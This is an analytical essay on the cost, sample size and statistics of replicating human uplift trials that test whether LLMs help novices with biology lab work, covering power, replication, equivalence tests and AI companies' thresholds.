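The average of $12,400 per participant overstates the cost of adding people to a trial, because it includes a share of the spending on design, approvals and pilots. Expanding a trial from 153 to 190 participants would cost $185,000 to $333,000 under the two assumptions, compared with about $460,000 at the average rate.

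The average may be too low for a new site. A team that pays the full fixed cost and recruits only 50 people would spend between $970,000 and $1.4 million, or $19,000 to $28,000 per participant. It would have to find and equip a laboratory, train staff and get its own approvals, and it would probably make some of the mistakes Active Site has already made.

### Pricing the larger trials

The table below shows the cost of the sample sizes that give 80% power on the primary endpoint with Fisher's test, at the observed base rate of 6.6%. That rate already counts dropouts as failures, so the sample sizes include no further allowance for them.

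| Purpose | Participants, both arms | Experienced team, existing laboratory | New team, one site | Copies of the whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat at the original size | 153 | $1.3–1.6 million | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Detect a tripling | 190 | $1.5–2.0 million | $2.1–2.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Detect a doubling | 560 | $3.4–5.3 million | $3.9–5.6 million | $7 million |
| Detect a 1.4-fold rise | 2,740 | $14–25 million | $15–25 million | $34 million |

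The ranges come from the two assumptions about cost per participant. For the experienced team, the table assumes that half of the fixed cost recurs. This is a guess, though Righetti expects later trials to take less time to set up because people have learned how to run them. The guess changes the estimate considerably for a repeat at the original size but very little for the large trials, where participants account for nearly all of the cost. The last column multiplies the number of participants by the average cost of $12,400 each, which is the right calculation when a funder pays for several complete trials and pools their results.

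None of these prices accounts for uncertainty about the base rate. Detecting a doubling would cost even an experienced team $6.6 million to $11 million if the true base rate is 3%, but $2 million or less if it is 14%. A funder who promises to pay for a trial that can detect a doubling therefore doesn't know the cost to within a factor of five.

The model also doesn't account for laboratory capacity. Active Site fitted 153 people into two shifts, so a trial with 560 participants would need four rounds in the same laboratory, and one with 2,740 would need 18. Active Site's two recruitment rounds in 2026 started about three months apart. At that pace, the smaller trial would take nearly 11 months and the larger one more than four years. To finish sooner, a team would have to open more sites, which would push the cost towards the figures in the last column.

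Large samples are not unusual in trials that involve no laboratory. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running AI uplift trials in biology, cybersecurity, software, medicine and other fields. The studies they discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000.

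### Whether money or staff is the bottleneck

Righetti argues that cost is less of a barrier than people might assume. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark made up of questions, cost $0.4 million to develop, and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. The trial's cost falls between the two. Righetti instead sees a shortage of people who can run such a trial, especially operations staff, and argues that funders should build dedicated teams rather than start afresh each time.

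In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, published by the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, Jasper Götting puts the price of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that of a well-powered uplift trial at millions. Götting calls this jump a "cost cliff". Götting thinks a trial that anyone could run, with ten friends and a laboratory rented for a weekend, would be hardly better than anecdote.

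Righetti helped run the trial, and Götting led the work on the Virology Capabilities Test. They disagree partly because they are counting different things. LAB-Bench shows that building a benchmark can cost more than running a trial, and its cost falls outside Götting's range. But a benchmark is cheap to reuse. If each benchmark tests ten models before it becomes too easy, the development cost per model is $290,000 for LAB-Bench and $40,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test. Repeating the Active Site trial costs at least $1.3 million each time, because the previous participants are no longer novices and new ones are needed. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues made the same point about reviewers who ask for a test of one more model, as if a trial could be rerun as easily as a benchmark.

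Righetti replies that models beat most biology benchmarks within months, which brings the yearly costs of benchmarks and trials closer together. Götting thinks that benchmarks typically last a few model generations and can be informative even when saturated. Götting has the better case on price per model tested. But a trial may still be the better purchase, because only a trial shows what novices can do in a laboratory, and Götting agrees that a good trial is stronger evidence.

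The staffing argument is plausible but harder to check, because nobody has published a count of the people who could run such a trial or of proposals that failed for lack of them. The Active Site team had to recruit 153 people who were free for four hours every weekday, keep one arm away from AI for eight weeks, and track thousands of hours of work without letting the scorers know who had done what. Assembling a second team with that experience would take longer than the few weeks in which a funder can approve a second grant. Righetti's article is also partly a recruitment appeal for Active Site, so some emphasis on hiring is expected.

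Whether staff or money is the tighter limit probably depends on the size of the trial. For a rerun of the original size, it is likely to be staff, especially if an independent team runs it. The rerun would cost about another $1.5 million, which should not be hard for the Active Site trial's funders to find, since they included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI companies. A trial that could detect a 1.4-fold rise would cost at least $14 million, so money would also be a serious obstacle. The balance also shifts when the participants are skilled. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, and one researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

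### Trials are slower than model releases

According to Righetti, an AI company typically has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The laboratory phase of the Active Site trial alone took eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. Analysis and writing took another six months. The participants used Claude Opus 4. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which they cite but did not test.

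This delay also makes the results less useful, a loss that budgets don't include. Some of the findings that the $1.9 million paid for were out of date within about a year, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts. The results for the internet arm should last longer. Righetti counts the measured base rate among the trial's main achievements, because people had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided.

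The model being tested can also change during a slow trial, outside the researchers' control. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests after an update and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If that happens halfway through, people in the same arm may have had different kinds of help. The problem is worse for a rerun, since the company may have withdrawn the original model altogether.

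Righetti proposes a trial about every six months, with more later, and also suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting as models appear. Götting thinks researchers might manage one a year for now. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, also think it unworkable to run a trial for every release, and suggest that several organisations could share a large one. At the experienced team's price, trials of the original size would cost $1.3 million to $1.6 million a year if run annually and about twice that if run every six months.

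Active Site's recent recruitment suggests that two rounds a year are practical. After the summer round, it recruited for an eight-week round starting in late September 2026, at the same pay. In both rounds it planned to have participants work with or without AI, alongside about 40 others. If that is the size of one shift, the two rounds together would have about as many people as the 2025 trial. Active Site did not describe either round as a rerun, and no results seem to be public yet. It also changed the entry conditions slightly, from less than two weeks of laboratory experience in the summer to "limited" experience in the autumn.

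How often a company should rerun a trial depends on what it can undo after releasing a model. Righetti's six-monthly schedule assumes that the company can tighten a released model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem. The schedule therefore works for models that people use through the company's own servers, but not for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, or where a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

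### What confidentiality adds

Some trials are confidential because their sponsors want to protect trade secrets or avoid publishing information that would help an attacker. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with researchers, who did not expect to publish three of them, for proprietary or security reasons. Neither Paskov and colleagues nor Righetti, Hong and colleagues nor Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate how much secrecy adds to the cost.

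A sponsor may need to vet staff and participants, pay for a secure site and keep the data on separate systems. These measures would raise the fixed cost by an amount that is hard to estimate, and would probably delay the start. Vetted participants may also expect higher pay. Every extra $10 an hour adds $1,560 per participant over 156 hours, or about $240,000 for a trial of 153 people.

Recruitment may be the greater difficulty. Active Site advertised at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston, and its adverts gave the address, the dates and the general nature of the tasks. A confidential study could disclose much less, or might have to recruit within an organisation. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited within Los Alamos, but their task took each person at most six days. A trial as demanding as Active Site's would take each employee away from other work for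 nearly four full weeks. An organisation might release ten people for that long, but releasing 150 would be difficult and releasing 560 probably wouldn't be feasible.

A confidential trial would also have trouble using the kind of outside help that Active Site had. Its sponsor would have to vet the advisers and committee members, or do without them. Some costs might fall, because a company testing its own model can already use it with the safety filters off and may not need to prepare the results for publication. Those savings are probably small compared with the cost of vetting and a secure site, but this is a guess without a published budget from any confidential trial.

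## Why a single rerun rarely confirms or refutes the first result

Suppose an experienced team repeats the Active Site trial at its original size, for about $1.5 million, and 13 of the 77 people in the LLM arm complete the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet arm. The result is statistically significant, with a risk ratio of 2.6. In the first trial, four people in the LLM arm and five in the internet arm completed the sequence, a risk ratio of 0.79. The two ratios don't differ significantly from each other (the two-sided p-value is about 0.15), so the same models, tested on the same kind of novice, could have produced both results by chance, even though most readers would conclude that one of the results was wrong.

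### Finding an effect and agreeing with the first trial

A rerun can test whether the model helps, judging by the new data alone, and whether the new estimate of uplift is consistent with the old one. Stahel (2025), in *Replicability*, treats these as separate measures of success, and they can give very different results. In 2015 a large collaboration published reruns of 100 psychology findings. Of the 97 effects that had been significant the first time, only 35 were significant again in the same direction. Yet about three quarters of the reruns gave estimates consistent with the originals, given the uncertainty in both studies.

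The usual shortcut is to compare verdicts: if one trial is significant and the other is not, the rerun has "failed". Hedges, in *The Statistics of Replication*, shows how badly this works. Suppose that the true effect is the same in both trials and that each has power η to detect it. Both trials are significant with probability η², and neither is with probability (1 − η)², so

probability of the same verdict = η² + (1 − η)².

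If two well-designed trials of the same real effect each have 80% power, there is a 68% chance that their results will be both significant or both non-significant. They will therefore seem to contradict each other about one time in three. The chance of agreement is lowest, at 50%, when each trial has 50% power. The Active Site trial on cell culture had roughly that power, if the observed difference is the true one.

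At even lower power, the verdicts match more often because both trials are more likely to miss the effect. If a model doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of Active Site's size would have about 24% power. The verdicts of two such trials would match 64% of the time, nearly always because both had missed the effect.

### Why agreement is harder to test than the effect itself

A proper test of agreement compares the two estimates. Hedges and Schauer (2019), in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication*, worked out how much power such a test has. Call the true effect θ₁ in the first trial and θ₂ in the rerun. The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. Call the two variances v₁ and v₂. The two trials have different participants, so their errors are independent, and subtracting one estimate from the other doesn't make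 independent errors cancel. Their variances add:

variance of the difference = v₁ + v₂.

If the trials are the same size and v₁ = v₂, the difference between their estimates has twice the variance of either estimate, so its standard error is √2 (about 1.41) times as large.

Now suppose that the first trial had 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. This requires θ₁ to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Suppose also that the true effect in the rerun is zero, perhaps because some quirk of the first laboratory produced the original effect. The true difference between the trials is then θ₁ itself, or 2.80 of the first trial's standard errors. The standard error of the comparison is 1.41 times as large, so the difference is only 2.80 / 1.41 = 1.98 of the comparison's standard errors. This is almost exactly the significance threshold of 1.96, so the comparison detects the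 difference only 51% of the time.

If one trial has a real effect, the other has none, and both have the usual 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference between them is about even. With 90% power in each trial, the chance rises only to 63%. For an 80% chance, the true difference must be 2.80 times the standard error of the comparison, or 3.96 times the standard error of each trial. A trial with an effect that large has 98% power, which Hedges and Schauer call unusual in medicine and social science.

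Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so going from an effect of 2.80 standard errors to one of 3.96 means doubling the size of both trials. Testing whether two trials agree therefore takes roughly four times as many people as testing for an effect in a single trial. If a model doubled the 6.6% base rate in the first trial and had no effect in the rerun, telling the two effects apart with 80% power would take about 540 people per arm in each trial by the sample-size formula, or nearly 2,200 novices altogether. At an experienced team's prices, each trial would cost between $6 million and $10 million.

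An effect that vanishes completely is also the easiest kind of disagreement to detect. Here is the power of the comparison when the first trial had 80% power:

| True effect in the rerun | Rerun of the same size | Rerun of unlimited size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 80% |
| Half the original effect | 17% | 29% |

The last column shows a limit that no budget can remove. The first trial's error stays in the comparison however large the rerun is, so the power to detect a disagreement can't exceed the first trial's power. Comparing the average of five reruns with the original has the same limit, because the average behaves like one big rerun.

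Confirming the first result is harder still. Finding no significant difference between the trials doesn't show that they agree, because the comparison may have lacked power. To show agreement, a team has to presume that the trials differ meaningfully unless the data show that the difference is small. Even if the true effects were identical and any difference smaller than the effect itself counted as small, two equal trials with 80% power would show agreement only about 32% of the time.

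The problem remains even without significance tests. Hedges and Schauer also consider a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the difference. If those beliefs carry a tenth as much information as the two trials, the Bayesian interval is still about 95% as wide as the ordinary one.

### Where a second Active Site trial would land

The same arithmetic gives a *prediction interval* for a rerun, which is the range in which its estimate should fall, at a stated level such as 95%, if only chance separates the two trials. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, derive it for several common measures so that researchers can calculate what to expect before they start. It is wider than the first trial's confidence interval because it allows for error in both trials. If the trials are the same size, the rerun's estimate falls inside the first trial's 95% confidence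 interval only about 83% of the time.

For the Active Site trial's primary endpoint, the confidence interval for the risk ratio was 0.24 to 2.62. Intervals for ratios are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the calculation starts by taking natural logarithms:

1. The logarithms of 0.24 and 2.62 are −1.43 and 0.96. Their midpoint is −0.23, which corresponds to the observed ratio of 0.79, and the interval extends 1.20 on either side.
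2. A rerun of the same size adds an equal variance of its own, so the distance becomes 1.20 × √2, or 1.69.
3. The new limits are −0.23 − 1.69 = −1.92 and −0.23 + 1.69 = 1.46. Converted back to ratios, they are about 0.15 and 4.3.

A second Active Site trial could find that the model cuts a novice's chances of success by 85%, or that it more than quadruples them, without contradicting the first trial. If the internet arm again had five successes, the LLM arm could have anywhere from one to about 20.

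In percentage points the range is narrower, from 13 points in the internet arm's favour to 10 points in the LLM arm's. The hypothetical rerun with 13 successes against five is well inside the range for ratios but at the edge of the range for percentage points. The choice of scale matters with so few successes, and a team should make it before seeing the results.

A larger rerun helps less than one might hope:

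| Participants in the rerun | Risk ratios compatible with the first trial |
|---|---|
| 153 | 0.15 to 4.3 |
| 306 | 0.18 to 3.4 |
| 612 | 0.21 to 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 0.24 to 2.6 |

Even if a rerun of unlimited size found that models exactly double the success rate, it would not contradict the Active Site trial. The result would be worth knowing, but it would not show that the first team had made a mistake.

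The more uncertain a first finding is, the harder it is for a rerun to disconfirm it, which *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, the report of a large rerun project, describes as somewhat ironic. In the Los Alamos pilot, an extreme case, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished on the first attempt. A rerun with exactly the opposite result would fall only just outside the 95% prediction interval.

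### The odds of repeating a promising result

Cell culture is the Active Site result people are most likely to want to repeat. The 13.5-point difference had a standard error of 7.8 points, which put the estimate about 1.75 standard errors above zero, just over the one-sided significance threshold of 1.645. If the true effect equals the observed difference, estimates from same-size reruns will scatter around 1.75 standard errors, and about 54% of them will clear the threshold. Under Fisher's test, which is stricter, about 47% will.

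The same goes for any estimate close to the significance threshold. *Power Calculations for Replication Studies (2020)* points out that a same-size rerun can be severely underpowered even when the original estimate is exactly right.

The original estimate usually isn't exactly right. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) used data from more than 40,000 medical trials to estimate how often results would repeat. A result with a two-sided p-value of 0.05 had less than a 30% chance of being significant again in an exact rerun. With a p-value of 0.005, the chance was only 50%.

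*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) found much the same in other fields. For a result with a p-value of 0.05, the chance that a same-size rerun would succeed was 25% in experimental economics and as low as 10% elsewhere. It was 34% for a larger collection of randomized trials in economics. A result in experimental economics needed a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance. The paper's method predicted the outcomes of actual reruns better than prediction markets had.

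Results often fail to repeat because the original studies had low power. Vu and Faridani show that journals' preference for positive results is not the cause, because it changes how many results with a p-value of 0.05 get into print but not how many of those results would repeat. A company that preregisters its wet-lab trial and reports every outcome will therefore have the same problem if the trial is small.

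Nobody has a comparable collection of wet-lab trials, so these figures are only a rough guide to cell culture. The studies also counted a rerun as successful only if it passed a two-sided test, which is harder to pass than the one Active Site used. A chance of success between a fifth and a half seems a fair guess for a rerun.

In *Modest replication probabilities of p-values–desirable, not regrettable*, a reply to an earlier analysis by Goodman, Senn (2025) argues that such numbers are desirable. The argument has some merit, because a second trial would be a waste of money if a p-value of 0.05 all but guaranteed its success. A result can also be right about the direction of an effect and still fail to repeat. van Zwet and Goodman estimate that the direction is correct 93% of the time when the p-value is 0.05.

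### How small trials exaggerate the effects they detect

The 13 successes in the imaginary rerun are the fewest that would have been significant against five, and they give a success rate of 16.9% and a risk ratio of 2.6. If the model really doubles the success rate, a trial with five successes in its internet arm will therefore either show no significant difference or overstate the effect, with a ratio of at least 2.6. If the true ratio is 1.4, any significant result from such a trial will overstate it by at least 80%.

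Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, use the term type M (magnitude) error for a statistically significant estimate that exaggerates the true effect. They measure it with the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is 1.12, which does little harm, but the exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power. Below 10%, a significant result also has an appreciable chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

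Even with a large sample, a statistically significant result can be misleading if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of nearly 3,000 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child. Other research suggests that any real difference is well under one point. Even if the difference were a full point, significant results from a survey of that size would exaggerate it eightfold on average, and 19% would have the wrong sign.

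Exaggeration does the most damage when someone uses the published effect to plan a rerun. Because of the square in the sample-size formula, an estimate that is twice too large leads to a rerun with a quarter of the people it needs. The table extends Gelman and Carlin's calculation to lower levels of power:

| Power of the first trial | Average exaggeration of significant results | Size of a rerun planned on that estimate, as a share of the size it needs |
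|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 times | 80% |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 50% |
| 17% | 2.5 times | 16% |
| 10% | 3.7 times | 7% |

If the first Active Site trial had produced the 13 successes against five, a planner who took the rates of 6.6% and 16.9% at face value would calculate that a rerun needs about 117 people per arm for 80% power. If the model actually doubles the success rate, that rerun has about 52% power and would need 250 people per arm to reach 80%. If the true ratio is 1.4, its power is about 19%. The rerun would then probably fail, and many people would take that as a refutation, even though the model does help.

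The primary result wasn't significant, so it has not been inflated by selection for significance. The cell culture result among regular attendees is more suspect because it was the most favourable of a dozen comparisons. Picking the best of several results exaggerates effects in much the same way as picking the significant ones.

Researchers who specialise in reruns have learned to allow for this. The standard formula for the size of a rerun, relative to the original, is

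relative size = (z_α + z_β)² / z₀²,

where z₀ is the number of standard errors between the original estimate and zero. For an original that was just significant in a two-sided test, z₀ is 1.96, and 80% power requires 7.85 / 3.84, or about twice as many people. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies (2018)* calculates that the figure rises to 3.7 times as many once the planner allows for uncertainty in the original estimate.

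A cruder remedy is to shrink the published effect before using the formula. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* notes that some projects reduce it by 25% or 50%, which makes the rerun 1.8 or 4 times as large. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* set a target of 90% power to detect two thirds of each original effect, and its reruns were on average 3.5 times the size of the originals. That is affordable for online experiments, but a wet-lab rerun 3.5 times the size of the Active Site trial would need about 535 novices and cost several million dollars.

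*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that Gelman and Carlin's measures don't help researchers design or interpret studies, and recommends testing against a minimum effect instead. The criticism is partly fair, since nobody can calculate an exaggeration ratio without assuming a true effect. But anyone choosing the size of a rerun must assume one anyway, and the example of 13 successes shows the risk of basing that assumption on a significant result from a small trial.

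### What a rerun is still worth

A single rerun adds information about the effect even when it can't settle whether the first trial was right, and Hedges and Schauer don't conclude that such reruns are worthless. If a second Active Site trial also found a ratio of 0.79, the combined interval would be roughly 0.3 to 1.9, which would exclude the doubling that the first trial could not. A company that wants to know how much its model helps may care more about this narrower interval than about whether two teams agree.

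A rerun can also expose gross errors. The Active Site trial did this for its own pilots, which had found a rate of 58.5% for cloning in the internet arm. The trial found 18%, and luck can hardly explain the gap. A second trial could check the base rate for the core sequence in the same way, by comparing its internet arm with the first trial's. With 76 people in each internet arm, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true base rate of 21% instead of 6.6%, but it would very likely miss a true rate of 10%.

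A successful rerun is also much more informative than a failed one. Vu and Faridani estimate that when a result in experimental economics has a p-value of 0.05, there is a 16% probability that the true effect is close to zero. That probability falls to 2% after a successful rerun of the same size but rises only to 21% after a failed one, because a small rerun often fails even when the effect is real. A sponsor that plans to drop a safety concern if the rerun finds nothing would therefore be acting on very little evidence.

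### When the rerun tests a different effect

All these calculations assume that the rerun measures the same thing as the first trial, which is rarely possible with AI models. Participants in the Active Site trial picked their own models. According to Hong and colleagues, OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. A new group would choose differently, even if all those models were still available. Few funders would pay to test models that most people have stopped using, so a rerun in late 2026 would almost certainly use newer ones.

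Any gap between the two results could come from the newer model, the different people and laboratory, a mistake in one of the trials, or chance. A single rerun provides only one number, which isn't enough to separate these four effects.

If a rerun with a 2026 model finds clear uplift, the most likely explanation is that models have improved, as the findings of Rodriguez and colleagues on cloning suggest. The first trial could still have been right about the models it tested. A rerun that finds no uplift would be more informative about the first trial, provided it is large enough to detect uplift. If a much better model gives none, the weaker models of 2025 probably gave none either.

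Different participants can change the result even with the same model. In the Active Site trial, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of passing cell culture. Participants who took that test averaged about 115, where the norm is 100. A more typical group would probably have a lower base rate, which would change the risk ratio. A model that doubles the odds of success raises the success rate 1.3-fold on a task that 55% of people can do unaided, but 1.9-fold on one that 6.6% can do. Hong and colleagues also expect novices to get better at using LLMs as they become more familiar with them, which would increase uplift even if the models stayed the same.

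Small scoring decisions also matter. The Active Site team lowered its pass threshold for virus production after the trial ended, but before anyone knew which participants were in which arm, because it had found that the small volumes of material it supplied made the original threshold unrealistic. A rerun that used the original threshold would make the task harder, even if the task kept the same name.

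Repeated measurements can disagree even in physics. Hedges collects estimates of the speed of light made from the 1870s onwards, and they differ by more than their stated errors can explain. So do recent estimates of the gravitational constant. Physicists usually attribute these differences to small biases in each laboratory rather than to changes in the constants, and they treat a modest amount of disagreement as normal. Results from wet-lab trials with human participants are unlikely to agree more closely.

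The prediction interval can be widened to include this variation. If the true risk ratio typically differs by about 30% from one trial to another, which is only a guess, the range for a same-size rerun of the Active Site trial widens from 0.15–4.3 to about 0.13–5.0. The change is small because chance already causes most of the uncertainty in a trial with nine successes. Differences between sites matter more in large trials, since adding participants at one site doesn't reduce them. Stahel points out that two trials are far too few to estimate how large these differences are, so a team with one rerun has to use an estimate from elsewhere or guess.

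Some difference between two trials can always serve as an excuse. FORRT, a group that promotes open research practices, acknowledges in its guide to reruns that unknown differences offer a way to reject any unwelcome result, and asks researchers to discuss each deviation from the original and its likely effect. Writing this list before the rerun starts would be better still. A company that plans to blame the recruitment site if its model shows uplift should have to say so in advance and state how large a difference it expects the site to make.

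The most direct way to separate the effect of changing models from other differences between the trials is to add a third arm to the rerun that uses the original models. Comparing this arm with the internet arm would test the first result, and comparing it with the new-model arm would measure how much the models had improved. The extra arm would require about 77 more people and cost roughly $400,000 to $700,000. It would also work only if the original models were still available, which a team can ensure for open-weight models by keeping a copy. But each comparison would still have only about 77 people per arm, and so no more power than the original trial.

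## How large a rerun must be to rule out an effect that matters

Two trials the size of the Active Site trial would more often than not both miss a model that doubled novices' odds of success. If a rerun also finds no significant difference, the two results won't prove that the models don't help novices, though many people will take them as proof. To show that any uplift is too small to matter, a team has to choose a margin and collect enough data to exclude effects that large. At the base rate Active Site observed, excluding a doubling takes about 730 novices, and excluding a 1.5-fold rise takes more than 2,100.

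### Why two null results don't add up

Some large rerun projects have counted a non-significant result (often called a "null result") as successfully replicated whenever the rerun was also non-significant. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, object that anyone can meet this criterion by making the rerun small enough. Two ten-person trials like the Los Alamos pilot would both be non-significant about 74% of the time even if the model raised the success rate from 20% to 60%.

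If a model has no effect, two trials at the 5% level will both find one only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%), so repeating a positive result protects against error. Two null results don't guarantee similar protection against missing a real effect, because the chance of missing it depends on the size of the trials.

Pawel and colleagues reanalysed 15 effects that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology had treated as null results in the original studies. The project counted 11 as replicated because neither the original study nor its replication found a significant effect. Pawel and colleagues tested whether both studies showed that the effect was small. Only four of the 15 pairs did, even with a generous margin equivalent to an odds ratio of about 3.8, and the other 11 were inconclusive. Reaching 11 successes would have required a margin of more than two standard deviations, which would treat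 very large effects as negligible. By a Bayesian measure, only one pair gave substantial evidence of no effect in both studies.

Readers make the same mistake with single trials. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the Active Site trial is titled *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, which is a stronger claim than nine successes can support.

### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

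Medical statisticians developed the *equivalence test* to check whether a cheaper treatment works about as well as an established one. Researchers using it assume that the effect is at least as large as the margin until the data show otherwise, whereas in an ordinary test they assume that there is no effect. If the margin is a risk ratio of 2, they have to show that the true ratio lies between ½ and 2. They can claim this if the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside that range, a rule that leads to a false claim at most 5% of the time.

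A safety team needs only the upper side of this test, because a model that lowers a novice's chance of success is not a biosecurity problem. The team can ignore the lower limit of the 90% interval and require only that the upper limit falls below the margin. That upper limit is a one-sided 95% bound, so if the true ratio is at or above the margin, the limit will fall below the margin at most 5% of the time.

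For the Active Site trial's primary endpoint, the one-sided upper bound is about 2.2. The published limit of 2.62 is higher because it is the top of a 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% above it. The trial therefore narrowly fails to exclude a doubling, with a p-value of about 0.07, but it would exclude a margin of 2.5. The full equivalence test gives a p-value of about 0.22 for a margin of 2, because the data can't exclude the possibility that the model more than halves the success rate.

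The trial came close to excluding a doubling partly by luck, because the LLM arm did slightly worse than the internet arm. If the models truly made no difference, a trial of this size would exclude a doubling only about 30% of the time.

A trial can pass an exclusion test and still find a statistically significant effect. For example, a very large trial might estimate a ratio of 1.3 with an interval from 1.1 to 1.6, which excludes both no uplift and a doubling. Stahel classifies such an effect as negligible, meaning that it is below the threshold that matters.

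### The number of novices needed

The sample-size calculation uses the logarithm of the risk ratio. With n people in each arm and true success rates p₀ and p₁, the variance of the estimated log ratio is approximately

(1 − p₀) / (n p₀) + (1 − p₁) / (n p₁).

If the model has no effect, both rates equal the base rate p and the variance is 2(1 − p) / (np). The estimates will scatter around zero, the logarithm of 1. For 80% power to exclude a margin M, the distance from zero to ln M has to be z_α + z_β standard errors, as in the formula for detecting an effect. Solving for n gives

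n per arm = (z_α + z_β)² × [2(1 − p) / p] / (ln M)².

At a base rate of 6.6%, the term in square brackets is 2 × 0.934 / 0.066, or 28.3. Multiplying by 6.18 gives 175. Dividing that by (ln 2)², or 0.480, gives about 364 people per arm for a doubling, and dividing it by (ln 1.5)², or 0.164, gives about 1,060 per arm for a 1.5-fold rise.

| Smallest rise to exclude | People per arm | Expected successes per arm | Cost for an experienced team |
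|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 68 | 4 or 5 | $1.3–1.5 million |
| 2.8-fold | 165 | 11 | $2.2–3.2 million |
| 2-fold | 364 | 24 | $4.2–6.8 million |
| 1.5-fold | 1,060 | 70 | $11–19 million |
| 1.25-fold | 3,510 | 232 | $36–64 million |

The formula slightly underestimates the required sample size when successes are few. A calculation based on score tests, the method Active Site used for its published intervals, gives about 80, 180, 380 and 1,080 people for the first four rows.

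Ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes more people than detecting one, which takes about 250 per arm by the earlier formula. The precision of a ratio depends mainly on the number of successes, and there are fewer successes when the model doesn't help. For the same reason, the required sample size depends heavily on the base rate. Ruling out a doubling would take about 830 people per arm if the true base rate is 3%, but only about 160 if it is 14%.

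The figures in the table also apply only if the model has no effect. If it raises the success rate by a factor of 1.4, close to the average that Hong and colleagues estimated across tasks, the estimates will centre much closer to the margin. Excluding a doubling would then take about 1,170 people per arm and cost $12 million to $21 million. A team that expects newer models to help a little would need a trial of about this size, because a smaller one would probably be inconclusive.

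### Bayes factors

An exclusion test tests the effect against a single margin. A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. It is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by the probability under the second. A factor of 1 favours neither. By convention, a factor of 3 is substantial evidence for the first hypothesis and 10 is strong evidence.

The Active Site trial, for example, had four successes in the LLM arm and five in the internet arm. The arms were almost the same size, so if the LLM makes no difference, each success is equally likely to come from either arm, and the probability of this split is 24.6%. If the LLM doubles the success rate, about two thirds of the successes should come from the LLM arm, and the probability falls to 10.2%. The Bayes factor is 24.6 / 10.2, or 2.4 in favour of no effect.

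The factor depends heavily on which effect size is compared with no effect. For a 1.4-fold rise it is only 1.3, so the trial barely distinguishes a modest effect from none. For a fivefold rise it is about 30, which is strong evidence against an effect that large.

Analysts usually spread their bets over a range of possible effects instead of choosing one. If θ̂ is the estimated log ratio and σ its standard error, and plausible effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

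√(1 + s²/σ²) × exp{−½ θ̂² [1/σ² − 1/(σ² + s²)]}.

For Active Site, θ̂ is about −0.23 and σ about 0.61. Setting s to 0.7, which treats doublings and halvings as typical, gives a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favor of no effect. Setting s to 3, which treats twentyfold effects as unremarkable, gives 4.7. The evidence for no effect seems to triple although the data are the same, because an alternative that includes absurdly large effects assigns little probability to any ordinary result. A company could therefore make its model look safer by assuming a very wide range of effects. Pawel and colleagues recommend fixing the range before collecting data and showing how the Bayes factor changes with other ranges.

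Bayes factors from separate trials multiply when the alternative is a single fixed effect. A second trial with the same four–five split of successes between the arms would therefore raise the factor against a doubling from 2.4 to 5.8. Together, the trials would be moderately good evidence against a doubling because of that split, not because both were non-significant.

A Bayes factor like this one tests for an effect of exactly zero, whereas an equivalence test allows for small effects. The two can disagree when samples are large. In one of the cancer biology pairs, with 514 observations in the original and 1,153 in the rerun, the data were incompatible with an effect of zero but compatible with a negligible one. An equivalence test is usually better for a safety decision, which depends on whether a model's uplift is large enough to matter.

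### The thresholds AI companies have used

All these calculations need a margin, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. The most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on the testing of each model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the six other companies it covers, including OpenAI. (OpenAI had run its written-task study with GPT-4 earlier.)

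| Model | Study | Threshold for concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Written plans, groups of 8–10 | 5× or more is significant added risk; 2.8× or less is acceptable | 2.53× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Written protocols by PhD-level experts | Above 2×, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 | 1.97×; 5.8 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Written protocols by PhD-level experts | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 failures |
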